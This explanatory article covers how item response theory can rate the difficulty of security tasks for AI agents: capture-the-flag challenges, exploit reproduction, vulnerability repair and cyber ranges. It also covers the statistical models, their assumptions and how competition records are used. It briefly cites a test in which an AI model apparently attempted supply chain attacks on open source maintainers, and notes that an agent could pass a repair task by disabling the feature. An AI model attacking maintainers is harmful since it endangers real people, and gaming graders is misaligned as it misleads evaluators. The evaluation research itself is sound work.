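# Measuring the difficulty of security tasks for AI agents with item response theory

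## Security tasks for AI agents and the problem of rating their difficulty

AI companies, government institutes and universities test the security skills of AI agents with exercises whose outcomes can be checked. An agent may have to recover a hidden string, trigger a known flaw in a program, repair faulty code or work its way through a simulated network. Success on an exercise means little unless its difficulty is known, and that difficulty has to be estimated.

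Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of the solvers who attempt them, whether people, teams or AI agents. It comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. The models use a response matrix, a table that records each solver's successes and failures on the tasks. They estimate ability and difficulty together on one shared scale, and a solver's chance of success depends on how far their ability is above or below the task's difficulty.

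### The tasks

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is the simplest kind of security task to score. Its author hides a secret string, the flag, in deliberately vulnerable software, and a solver can read the flag only by finding and exploiting the weakness. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) distinguish two formats in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. In the "Jeopardy" format, each challenge stands alone and belongs to a category such as cryptography, web security or reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). In the attack-and-defence format, teams protect their own services while attacking their opponents'.

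According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a Jeopardy challenge for an agent consists of a description, some starter files and an evaluator. The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, where it runs a command, reads the output and decides on the next command. When it submits a string, the evaluator compares it with the flag and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is coarse because an agent that was one step from the end gets the same 0 as one that never found the weakness. Some evaluators therefore give partial credit. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten agents attempted ten challenges three times each and were scored by the share of checkpoints they reached. The strongest agent completed about a third of the benchmark on average.

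Exploit-reproduction tasks start from real flaws that developers have already fixed. The benchmark CyberGym has 1,507 of them, from 188 open-source projects. According to Yan, the agent normally receives the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. The grader runs that input on the code from before and after the fix, and the attempt counts only if the old version crashes and the fixed one does not. CyberGym also varies how much information the agent receives, with four levels ranging from the code alone to the code, the description, a record of the crash and the fix. Each flaw therefore yields four tasks, presumably of quite different difficulty, which suggests that difficulty depends on the whole set-up and not only on the flaw.

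In an audit-and-repair task, the agent has to find and fix vulnerabilities in software. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 such tasks, made by planting new vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, and covers 185 types of weakness. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and the threats it faces, but is not told what the weakness is, where it is or how many places need fixing. Each agent makes four attempts per task, with an hour for each and no internet access. An attempt passes only if the patched program blocks the prepared exploits and still passes the tests of its ordinary functions. Without the second condition, an agent could pass by switching off the vulnerable feature.

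A cyber range is a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities in which the agent must carry out an attack in many stages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes one such range in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The range has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack chain, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI scores each run by the number of steps completed.

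### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

An agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools over many steps. That software, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, memory and instructions. The choice of scaffold can have a very large effect on results. Yan discusses a set of 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, captured critical assets in 3 networks with the best previous scaffold and in 37 with a new one. In the new scaffold, the model planned in broad steps and specialised helpers worked out the detailed commands. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found a smaller effect in attack-and-defence exercises, where the pairing of model and scaffold changed results by a factor of up to 2.6.

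The other important setting is the token budget, which caps how much text an agent may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with every doubling of the budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A low cap therefore makes hard tasks look harder and narrows the gap between old and new models.

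Heavy token use is not necessarily a sign of skill. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, token use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million per run, depending on the model, and the models that used more did not reliably do better.

### Why a pass rate misleads

The usual summary of a test is the pass rate, the share of tasks an agent solved. Suppose one laboratory gives Agent 1 ten beginners' challenges and it solves five. Another laboratory gives Agent 2 ten challenges from a professional competition, and it also solves five. Both laboratories report 50%. Now suppose each agent also attempts the other's suite:

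| (invented figures) | Beginners' suite | Professional suite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Agent 2 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Agent 2 is far more capable, but readers could not have learned this from the two original reports. Pass rates can also change without any change in the agents. If the second laboratory adds the ten beginners' challenges to its suite, Agent 2's pass rate rises from 50% to 75%.

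Published results pose the same problem. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 353 tasks in which agents find and repair vulnerabilities, and the best agent succeeded on 28.33%. Six weeks later, the best agent on CWE-bench, also a find-and-repair benchmark, passed 67% of its attempts. We cannot tell from these percentages whether the agents were better or the tasks were easier, because SecProbe uses software that AI agents wrote for the purpose, CWE-bench uses real projects, and the two benchmarks have different graders.

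Even when agents attempt the same tasks, their ranking can depend on how success is measured. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report the average share of attempts that pass and the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in four attempts. GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the first measure, 64.2% to 57.6%, but loses on the second, 72.8% to 73.6%. Astra tends to either pass a task every time or fail it every time, so extra attempts help it little.

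### What difficulty figures are for

The most obvious use of a single difficulty scale is comparing agents that attempted different tasks. In the invented example, five professional challenges would then count for more than five beginners' challenges.

Difficulty ratings also help evaluators choose tasks. An evaluator learns almost nothing from a task that every agent solves or every agent fails. Computerised exams such as the GRE already use a candidate's earlier answers to pick later questions, and Luo and colleagues do the same with agents. After each round of testing, they estimate the agents' abilities, then select or build tasks that are informative at that level. They obtained comparable ability estimates with up to 29.5% fewer tasks than simpler selection methods.

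A third use is noticing when a suite has become too easy to measure further progress. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench, so that benchmark can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Results broken down by difficulty make it easier to see how much improvement a benchmark can still measure. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security testing company Irregular reports gains over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges of its benchmark, but neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite.

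Difficulty ratings matter more when they inform judgements of risk. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. Outside analysts use difficulty more directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) converts a model's score on Cybench, a set of professional CTF challenges, into a list of tasks that the model can presumably do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 tasks, or 48% of the 42 in the paper's list. The calculation assumes that these were the easiest 48%, ranked by how quickly human teams first solved them. If agents find a different set of tasks easy, the risk model will be based on the wrong skills.

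Task difficulty also matters for measuring trends. AISI defines a security task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it, and tracks the length of tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Any error in the lengths assigned to the tasks directly affects the trend.

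### Where the figures come from, and what to ask of them

Evaluators get difficulty figures from four sources. Competition records give the first solve time, the interval between a challenge's release and its first correct solution, which in Cybench runs from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Timing experts on a task measures human time directly, and AISI has these timings for over a third of the tasks behind its trend. Experts can also estimate how long a task would take or rate how much experience it requires, as with AISI's four levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". The fourth source is agents' own results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted an IRT model to the outcomes of eleven agents on CWE-bench.

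These sources can give different difficulty estimates for the same task, so it helps to set out five tests for a defensible estimate before looking at the evidence.

1. Other people can reproduce it. Given the same tasks, solvers and settings, a second group should arrive at about the same figure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary desktop and web software, argues that scores are comparable only when testers fix and disclose the software versions and the scaffold. The grader needs checking too: in an audit of 150 recorded failures, 16 turned out to be correct work that the grader had rejected, and every such error makes a task look harder than it is. Secrecy complicates matters. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released 100 of their tasks with the record of every attempt, but they keep 150 private so that no model can have trained on them,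 and outsiders cannot recompute the figures for those.

2. It states its uncertainty. AISI redraws its tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and recalculates each model's result, which shows how much the answer depends on the particular tasks in the suite. For the longest tasks it depends on them heavily, because only six take eight hours or more. A first solve time of nine hours, which rests on one team on one day, has a margin of error as well, even if nobody has worked it out.

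3. It names the solvers and the conditions it holds for. AISI's statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good model: an 80% success rate on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, in AISI's own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. Leaving out the kind of solver is riskier than it may seem. On one cryptography challenge in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 51% of human teams succeeded and 75% of agents did. Refusals belong among the conditions too. CWE-bench counts an attempt as failed when a model's safety filter blocks the request, so some of its "hard" tasks may simply be ones that certain models decline.

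4. It does not depend on which capable solvers happened to take part. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading agent on CWE-bench, never solved 52 of the 250 tasks. Add the next two agents, which are about equally strong overall, and the number of unsolved tasks falls to 24. With all eleven agents it is 20. Part of that drop comes simply from more attempts, but the leading agents do have different strengths, and an evaluator who had tested only one of them would have rated dozens of tasks as out of reach when a rival of similar ability could solve them.

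5. It predicts the results of new solvers. A model can describe the table it was fitted to very well and still fail here. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), an IRT model fitted to agents' results gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. That is a close fit, but to results already in the table. The stricter check is to estimate the difficulties from some agents, leave others out, and see whether the estimates anticipate which tasks the omitted agents solve. Evaluators mostly want difficulty figures for the sake of the next model, which by definition was not in anyone's data when they built the scale.

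## How item response theory estimates difficulty

Schools dealt with unequal tests long before AI evaluators did. Classical test theory, which dates from the 1920s, works with a pupil's total mark, while IRT works with the answer to each question. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) traces IRT to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh. F. M. Lord of the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher, then spent decades developing the theory and the computer programs it needed. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler model in the 1960s, and B. D. Wright of the University of Chicago brought it to the people who write and run tests.

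Researchers applied item response theory to language models much later. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) credits Lalor and colleagues (2019) with introducing difficulty estimates based on machines' answers instead of people's. Rodriguez and colleagues followed in 2021 with leaderboards that estimate how hard each question is, how well it separates strong models from weak ones and whether it can be answered at all.

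Agents cost far more to test than pupils do. Luo and colleagues put the cost of running their 353 repair tasks once, with nine models in two scaffolds, at about $5,000. A response matrix for agents often has only a dozen rows, one per agent, while a school test may have thousands of pupils. Many of the problems described below come from this small number of agents.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model gives each solver one number, the ability θ, and each task one number, the difficulty b. The chance P that the solver succeeds is

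P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The probability of success, P, depends only on the difference between the agent's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, P is one half. The natural logarithm of the odds of success, P / (1 − P), equals θ − b, so the unit of the scale is called the logit. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on any task.

Here are the chances for three agents and three tasks:

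| | Task at b = −1 | Task at b = 1 | Task at b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at θ = −1 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Agent at θ = 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Agent at θ = 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

The middle agent on the middle task and the strongest agent on the hardest task both have a 27% chance of success, because each agent's ability is one logit below the task's difficulty. The effect of an extra logit of ability depends on the starting chance. It raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

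Plotting P against θ for one task gives an S-shaped curve called the item characteristic curve. Baker describes difficulty as the location on the ability scale where the curve rises. In the Rasch model, every task has the same curve, shifted left or right.

### Letting tasks differ in discrimination

Real tasks may not all have the same curve. Success on one may depend on a single technique that an agent either commands or lacks, and success on another may depend partly on luck. The two-parameter model (2PL) therefore adds a discrimination a for each task:

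P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The larger a is, the steeper the curve, and the better the task separates agents just below b from agents just above it. If a = 1 for every task, the model reduces to the Rasch model.

The extra parameter changes what "harder" means. Compare two invented tasks:

| | Task X (a = 2, b = 1) | Task Y (a = 0.5, b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at θ = 0 | 12% | 32% |
| Agent at θ = 2 | 88% | 56% |

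In the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, a task's difficulty b is the ability at which a solver has even odds of success. If two tasks differ in discrimination, their curves cross, and a weak agent can be more likely to solve the task with the higher b. The order of the two tasks can therefore depend on who attempts them, as Stemler and Naples (2021) point out in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*. Rasch curves never cross, so the order is the same for every agent. This makes the Rasch model easier to interpret, but it fits poorly if discriminations differ.

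A small response matrix may not support the 2PL. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted the Rasch model and the 2PL to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields, none of them security. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. The Rasch model did better on 21 benchmarks, and on the other four the 2PL calculation did not run reliably. Most of the benchmarks had results from only 12 language models, so the outcome may reflect that small number as much as the tasks themselves.

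Luo and colleagues use the 2PL for security repairs but also tried the Rasch model. It gave nearly the same ranking of agents (a rank correlation of 0.96) and 16 of the same 20 tasks for the next round of testing. The choice of model therefore seems to matter little for ranking agents, though the difficulty estimates for individual tasks could differ more than the rankings do.

Some IRT models also give each curve a floor and a ceiling. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The floor is the chance of guessing correctly, and the ceiling is the highest success rate a very able AI model can reach. Floors matter for multiple-choice questions but hardly for CTF challenges, where an agent is very unlikely to guess the flag. Ceilings could matter more, because grading errors and refusals can keep even the best agent below 100%, and a Rasch or 2PL fit will treat that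 shortfall as difficulty.

### Repeated attempts

Agents often attempt a task several times. If an agent makes n attempts, each with chance P, the probability of exactly c successes follows the binomial formula:

Pr(c) = [n! / (c! (n − c)!)] × P^c × (1 − P)^(n − c)

The agent at θ = 0 has a 27% chance of solving the task at b = 1 on each attempt. In four attempts, it has a 29% chance of no successes, 42% of one, 23% of two and 6% of three or more. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues model the number of successes this way for CWE-bench. Liu and colleagues instead reduce some repeated trials to a single result, counting the task as solved if at least half of them succeed. This is simpler, but it treats two successes in four the same as four in four.

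The binomial formula assumes that attempts are independent, like coin tosses. They usually are not, and the section on precision describes the consequences.

### From outcomes to estimates

An evaluator sees only the outcomes and has to estimate the abilities and difficulties from them. The usual method is to find the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. The probability of the outcomes, as a function of the unknown values, is called the likelihood.

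It helps to start with a case where we already know the abilities. Suppose the three agents at −1, 0 and 2 each try a new task once, and only the strongest succeeds. For any candidate difficulty, we multiply the chances of the three outcomes:

| Candidate b | Weakest fails | Middle fails | Strongest succeeds | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
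| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

A difficulty of −1 makes the two failures unlikely, and a difficulty of 3 makes the success unlikely. The likelihood is highest at about b = 1.24, where the three agents' probabilities of success add up to 1, the number of successes that occurred. In every Rasch fit by maximum likelihood, the best difficulty is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number.

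Normally the abilities are unknown too. A simple program starts with rough guesses for both, based on pass rates. It then alternates between improving the difficulty estimates with the abilities fixed and improving the ability estimates with the difficulties fixed, until the estimates barely change.

The abilities and difficulties have no unique values until the evaluator fixes a scale. As *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* points out, adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. An agent of ability 2 facing a task of difficulty 1 has the same chance of success as an agent of ability 102 facing a task of difficulty 101. The evaluator must therefore choose the zero, for instance by setting the average ability to zero. In the 2PL the unit is arbitrary as well, because doubling every ability θ and difficulty b and halving every discrimination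 a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Evaluators usually fix the unit by requiring the abilities to have a standard deviation of about 1. Statisticians call this the problem of identification. Because of it, a difficulty of 1.5 has no meaning outside the fit it came from.

If all three agents fail a task, its difficulty has no finite estimate. The best-fitting b would have to make the expected number of successes zero, but P stays above zero however hard the task is. The likelihood is 0.68 at b = 3 and 0.94 at b = 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as b increases. Similarly, the estimate goes to minus infinity for a task that every agent solves, and an agent that solves every task or none has no finite ability estimate.

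Many evaluators avoid this by adding a prior, a statement of which difficulties are plausible before any results come in. Sun and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In our example, that prior gives the unsolved task a most probable difficulty of about 1.1. Widening the standard deviation to 3 raises this estimate to 3.0, even though the agents' results are the same. The original prior also lowers the estimated difficulty of the task that only the strongest agent solved, from 1.24 to about 0.4. The prior matters less with more data, and Sun and colleagues found that other reasonable priors gave very similar estimates. However, the estimate for a task that no agent has solved still depends mostly on the prior.

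Liu and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable and leave out the Cybench challenges that no model solved. This is defensible, but it removes the hardest tasks from the scale, which matter most for the next generation of agents. Reporting a lower bound on their difficulty would keep these tasks on the scale. In the example, three failures would be less than 5% likely if the difficulty were below about 0.1, so an evaluator could report the task as "harder than 0.1".

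### What the model adds to a pass rate

Item response theory adds very little if the goal is only to rank tasks and every agent tries every task equally often. The number of successes is then the only thing that distinguishes one task from another in a Rasch fit, so the model ranks tasks by pass rate, with the lowest pass rate as the most difficult. It also ranks agents by pass rate, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note about their own fit.

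The model becomes useful when the table has gaps. Suppose only agents at θ = 2 have tried one task, only agents at θ = −1 have tried another, and half the attempts succeeded on each. The pass rates are equal, but the estimated difficulties are 2 and −1. An agent at θ = 0 would have a 12% chance on the first task and a 73% chance on the second. Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for not using failure rates, which reflect how many models failed but not how capable those models were. Gaps are common because laboratories drop old models and add new tasks. Liu and colleagues fitted their 2PL model to a table with results in only 51% of its cells.

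Item response theory also puts agents and tasks on a shared scale, so an agent's ability θ and a task's difficulty b predict how likely the agent is to solve the task, even if nobody has run that pair. An agent's 60% pass rate and a task's 40% pass rate are not enough to make this prediction. Comparing these predictions with actual results tests the scale. The fit also produces standard errors, so readers can judge whether two tasks differ in difficulty.

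### Joining two suites with anchor tasks

Suppose two laboratories test different agents on different suites, and each sets the average ability of its own agents to zero. Their difficulties are not comparable, because the two zeros stand for different agents. Anchor tasks, which both laboratories give to their agents, solve this. Here are invented results for three of them:

| Anchor task | Difficulty in Laboratory 1 | Difficulty in Laboratory 2 | Difference |
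|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The same tasks look about 1.5 logits easier in Laboratory 2, so its agents must be about 1.5 logits stronger on average. Adding 1.5 to all of Laboratory 2's abilities and difficulties puts them on Laboratory 1's scale, so a task that Laboratory 2 placed at 1.0 moves to 2.5. In the 2PL, the evaluator also has to multiply Laboratory 2's abilities and difficulties by a constant to match the units. Alternatively, the evaluator can put all the results in one table, leave the missing cells blank and fit a single model. The anchors link the two laboratories' results in that model too. Educational testers call this process test equating.

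The shift estimated from the anchors has its own error, which carries over to the difficulty estimate of every task from Laboratory 2. If each anchor's difficulty has a standard error of 0.5 in each laboratory, the shift has a standard error of about 0.4 with three anchors and about 0.2 with ten. Having several anchors also helps the evaluator identify a bad one. If somebody publishes a solution to task B between the two tests, the difference between its two difficulty estimates will stand out from the other anchors' differences, and the evaluator can drop it as an anchor.

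Agents can also serve as anchors, and they work better than pupils. A pupil may tire or learn something between two exams, while an evaluator can run the same model with the same scaffold and token budget on both suites. *DARE* (2026), which predicts the difficulty of software-repair tasks, uses two agents that have run on all of its benchmarks to align them. It measures difficulty by failure rates rather than IRT, and it cautions that its difficulty levels hold for the agents tested on the benchmark in question. If two suites share neither tasks nor agents, the results contain no information about the shift, so the evaluator has to make an assumption, such as that both groups of agents are equally able.

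### How precise an estimate is

Each run adds information about a task's difficulty. In the Rasch model, this information is P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely. If we treat the agents' abilities as known, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. The three-agent example above gives a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% interval from roughly −1.6 to 4.1, so three runs leave the difficulty very uncertain.

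In a more realistic case, 11 agents each try a task four times, with about a 50% chance of success on each run. The 44 runs supply 44 × 0.25 = 11 units of information, so the standard error of the difficulty estimate is 1/√11, or about 0.30 logits. The 95% interval extends about 0.6 logits either way. For an agent whose true chance of success is 50%, predictions within that interval range from 36% to 64%.

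This method assumes that runs are independent, but an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated runs on 228 software tasks. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of runs, while a model that assumed independent runs predicted about 60%. Some of that gap arises because the model used only how long each task takes people, and tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, but independence is still not a safe assumption.

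Suppose, then, that runs by the same agent on the same task correlate at 0.6. This multiplies the variance by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 44 runs are worth about 16 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 0.50. The same calculation shows which extra runs are worth paying for:

| Design | Standard error, independent runs | Standard error, correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 agents, 1 run each | 0.60 | 0.60 |
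| 11 agents, 4 runs each | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 11 agents, 20 runs each | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 44 agents, 1 run each | 0.30 | 0.30 |

After a few repeats, more runs by the same agents add almost nothing to the estimate of difficulty. Adding new agents improves it, but only if they differ substantially from the others. Several versions of one model probably share strengths and weaknesses, and if so, 44 agents provide less information than the table suggests.

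A task's difficulty is harder to estimate when it is far from the agents' ability. If the 44 runs had a success chance of 5% instead of 50%, the standard error would be about 0.7 with independent runs and almost 1.2 with correlated ones. In the 2PL, the information is a²P(1 − P), so steeper tasks are more informative if their difficulty is near the agent's ability. Adaptive testing therefore chooses the most informative task each time. Luo and colleagues tested this on agents whose results had not been used to estimate the difficulties. They needed 140 tasks to reduce the typical error in ability to 0.15, compared with 181 with random choice.

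Instead of using the formula, an evaluator can resample the data, as AISI does for its own results, refit the model to each redrawn set and see how much each difficulty estimate moves. If the evaluator redraws single runs as though they were independent, the result will be too optimistic in the same way as the formula. A cruder check is to leave out one solver at a time. When Sun and colleagues did this with their 12 models, the new difficulties correlated with the old ones at 0.99 on average and never below 0.91. This suggests that the order of the tasks is fairly stable, but a high correlation can still occur with sizeable errors on individual tasks, especially when a benchmark covers a wide range of difficulty.

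### What the model assumes

The Rasch model and the 2PL both describe a solver by a single number. Security work does not fit this assumption well because it has separate specialities. Breaking a weak cipher takes mathematics, while finding a flaw in a web application takes knowledge of how browsers and servers exchange data, and a solver can be good at one and poor at the other.

If one agent has an ability of 2 in cryptography and 0 in web security, and another has the reverse, both come out at about θ = 1 on a mixed suite. The model therefore gives each a 50% chance on a cryptography task at b = 1, but their true chances are 73% and 27%. These errors cancel in the overall pass rate, which makes them hard to notice. The difficulty estimates are also affected. If the evaluator replaces the web specialist with a second cryptography specialist, all the cryptography tasks will seem easier.

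The standard way to test whether one ability per solver is enough is to fit a model with two or more and see whether it predicts results better. This requires many solvers. When Sun and colleagues fitted two and three abilities to their 15 smaller benchmarks, most of the calculations failed to converge. The failures show that the data could not support more abilities, not that one is enough. A more modest test is to estimate abilities separately from the cryptography tasks and the web tasks, then check whether the two sets of estimates agree within their errors.

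The evidence from security tasks is mixed so far. On CWE-bench, the leading agent varies by class of weakness: Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead three of the ten classes outright, Gemini 4 Argon leads two and Muse Wonder one. This could reflect specialisation, but chance alone would often change which agent leads, because the four agents are within three percentage points of each other overall and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. Luo and colleagues tested the assumption of a single ability score more directly, with a 2PL that allows each agent its own strengths by programming language and security category. The agents' overall order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). A single score is probably good enough to tell strong agents from weak ones. It is less reliable for predicting which of two similar agents will solve a given cryptography task, and neither study settles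 that question.

The second assumption is independence, which means that once we know a solver's ability and a task's difficulty, other outcomes do not help us predict the result. Repeated runs violate this assumption, as we have seen, and so do tasks that share material. For example, CyberGym makes four tasks out of each flaw, and an agent that understands the flaw is likely to do well on several of them. To test for independence, evaluators subtract the predicted probability of success from each actual outcome. If the remainders for two tasks rise and fall together across agents, the tasks have something in common that the model does not include. The usual remedy is to add a shared term for related tasks, so that the model does not treat them as separate evidence.

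The models also assume that a better solver has a better chance on every task. Sun and colleagues check this before fitting, by counting how often a weaker model beats a stronger one on the same item. They accept a benchmark if this happens in no more than 30% of comparisons. Among their four agent benchmarks, the highest rate was 25%, on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants. Security tasks could violate the assumption if newer models are both more capable and more likely to refuse, because success on a sensitive task may then fall as ability rises.

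Passing all these tests does not make a scale valid. Baker stresses that difficulty and discrimination describe the shape of an item's curve, not whether the item measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A suite of puzzles could fit the Rasch model perfectly and still have little to do with attacking or defending real systems.

### When a task is harder for one group

The remaining assumption is that a task has the same difficulty for all solvers. If a task is harder for one group of solvers than for another group of equal ability, the assumption fails and the task shows differential item functioning. The groups might be people and agents, or agents with and without internet access.

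Differential item functioning requires a difference between test-takers of equal ability. Agents did better than human teams on the cryptography challenge mentioned in Section 1, but this alone is not differential item functioning, because the agents may have been stronger overall. The challenge would show differential item functioning if teams and agents with the same results on the other challenges still differed on this one.

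An evaluator can test for it by adding a term to the Rasch model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − d × g

Here g is 1 for solvers in one group and 0 for solvers in the other, and d is the extra difficulty the first group faces on this task. If d is clearly different from zero, the task does not have a single difficulty for both groups. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit the model to each group separately, link the two scales with anchor tasks, and compare each task's two difficulties.

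With small groups, this test can detect only large differences. If each group's difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.5 logits, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.7, and only gaps of 1.4 logits or more can be distinguished from chance. The test would probably miss a task that was three times harder for one group, measured by the odds of success. Testing every task in a suite also risks false positives. If a suite had 250 tasks and no real differences, about 12 would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the evaluator needs a stricter threshold.

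The method also cannot detect whether a suite as a whole favours one group, however much data we collect, because it only detects tasks that are out of line with the rest of the suite. If every task were one logit harder for people than for agents, the model would underestimate people's ability relative to agents by one logit and flag none of the tasks. The anchor tasks therefore have to be ones that we have good reason to think are fair to both groups.

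### Explaining difficulty by the features of a task

The models so far estimate a difficulty for each task without saying where it comes from. Explanatory IRT adds a regression. It treats b as a sum of contributions from features of the task, plus a remainder that the features do not explain:

b = γ₀ + γ₁ × (feature 1) + γ₂ × (feature 2) + … + remainder

The features might be the size of the code, the number of flaws or the type of weakness. Nguyen and Fithian, for instance, use the time a task takes people and the family of tasks it belongs to. The program estimates the weights γ together with the abilities, so results from similar tasks help estimate the difficulty of a task with few results. The equation also gives a provisional difficulty for a task that nobody has tried. This estimate is less reliable when the remainder is large.

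Task features can leave much of the variation in difficulty unexplained. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 56 video-editing tasks for agents and tested many features as predictors of difficulty. The collection a task came from explained half of the variation. Within a collection, no descriptive feature or required skill predicted difficulty after correction for the number of features tested. A regression on such data mostly learns where the tasks came from, which doesn't help predict the difficulty of a task from a new source.

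Regression cannot show that a feature causes difficulty, since large programs may differ from small ones in many other ways. Luo and colleagues generate their own tasks, so they could run an experiment. They made 30 sets of three tasks, keeping the type of weakness and the kind of software the same within each set and varying only the task's complexity. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in a simple scaffold, attempted each task five times and passed 44% of attempts on the easy versions, 27% on the medium ones and 13% on the hard ones. When they changed one feature at a time, more complicated vulnerabilities lowered the pass rate by 13 percentage points, more demanding tests by 10 and larger repositories by 8. Only 73% of the sets came out in the intended order from easy to hard.

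## Difficulty from human competition records

Hacking competitions produce tables of successes and failures far larger than any that evaluators have built for agents. In 2019, 46,052 teams registered for picoCTF, a free Carnegie Mellon University competition with 124 challenges, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Evaluators can often use such records to estimate how difficult tasks are for people without paying anyone to take a test. But organisers design competitions to pick a winner, and the records suit that purpose better than measuring difficulty.

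### What organisers record

Organisers label a challenge's difficulty before anyone has played it. At the campus competition in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the organisers sorted 17 new challenges into easy, medium and hard, worth 300, 500 and 1,000 points. Fixed points like these add no information to the label. Labels also depend on the expected audience. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) judged a challenge with the highest difficulty rating in a collection from a university-level competition to be comparable to one of their own tasks that a team had first solved in 45 minutes. Their hardest task took more than a day.

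Many competitions lower a challenge's point value as more teams solve it. At the SHEcurity CTF (2026), a challenge starts at 500 points and loses 10 for each solver, down to a minimum of 100. The final value therefore depends only on the number of solvers, and it doesn't distinguish between challenges with 40 or more solvers, which all end at 100 points.

The remaining two measures, the first solve time and the number of teams that solved the challenge, agree fairly well within one event. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* compares them on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. On logarithmic scales, either measure accounted for about 88% of the variation in the other. The solve count is steadier when many teams succeed, because the first solve time depends on a single team.

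Converting a solve count into a solve rate requires choosing which teams to include in the denominator, and the choice is not obvious. Only 18,201 of picoCTF's registered teams in 2019 solved anything. Counting just those teams raises every solve rate by a factor of 2.5, which makes the hardest challenges look about 0.9 logits easier. The order of the challenges stays the same, but a comparison with another event could change. Events also have no standard format. *CTF Events* (2021), a survey of 879 events conducted by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found wide variation in team size and scoring.

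### How Cybench got its first solve times

Cybench is the best-known attempt to use competition records to measure how difficult tasks are for agents. Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, preferring events whose challenges still ran and came with good written solutions. They also wrote a solution script for every task, which they run automatically to check that the task can be solved.

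| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the first solve times |
|---|---|---|---|
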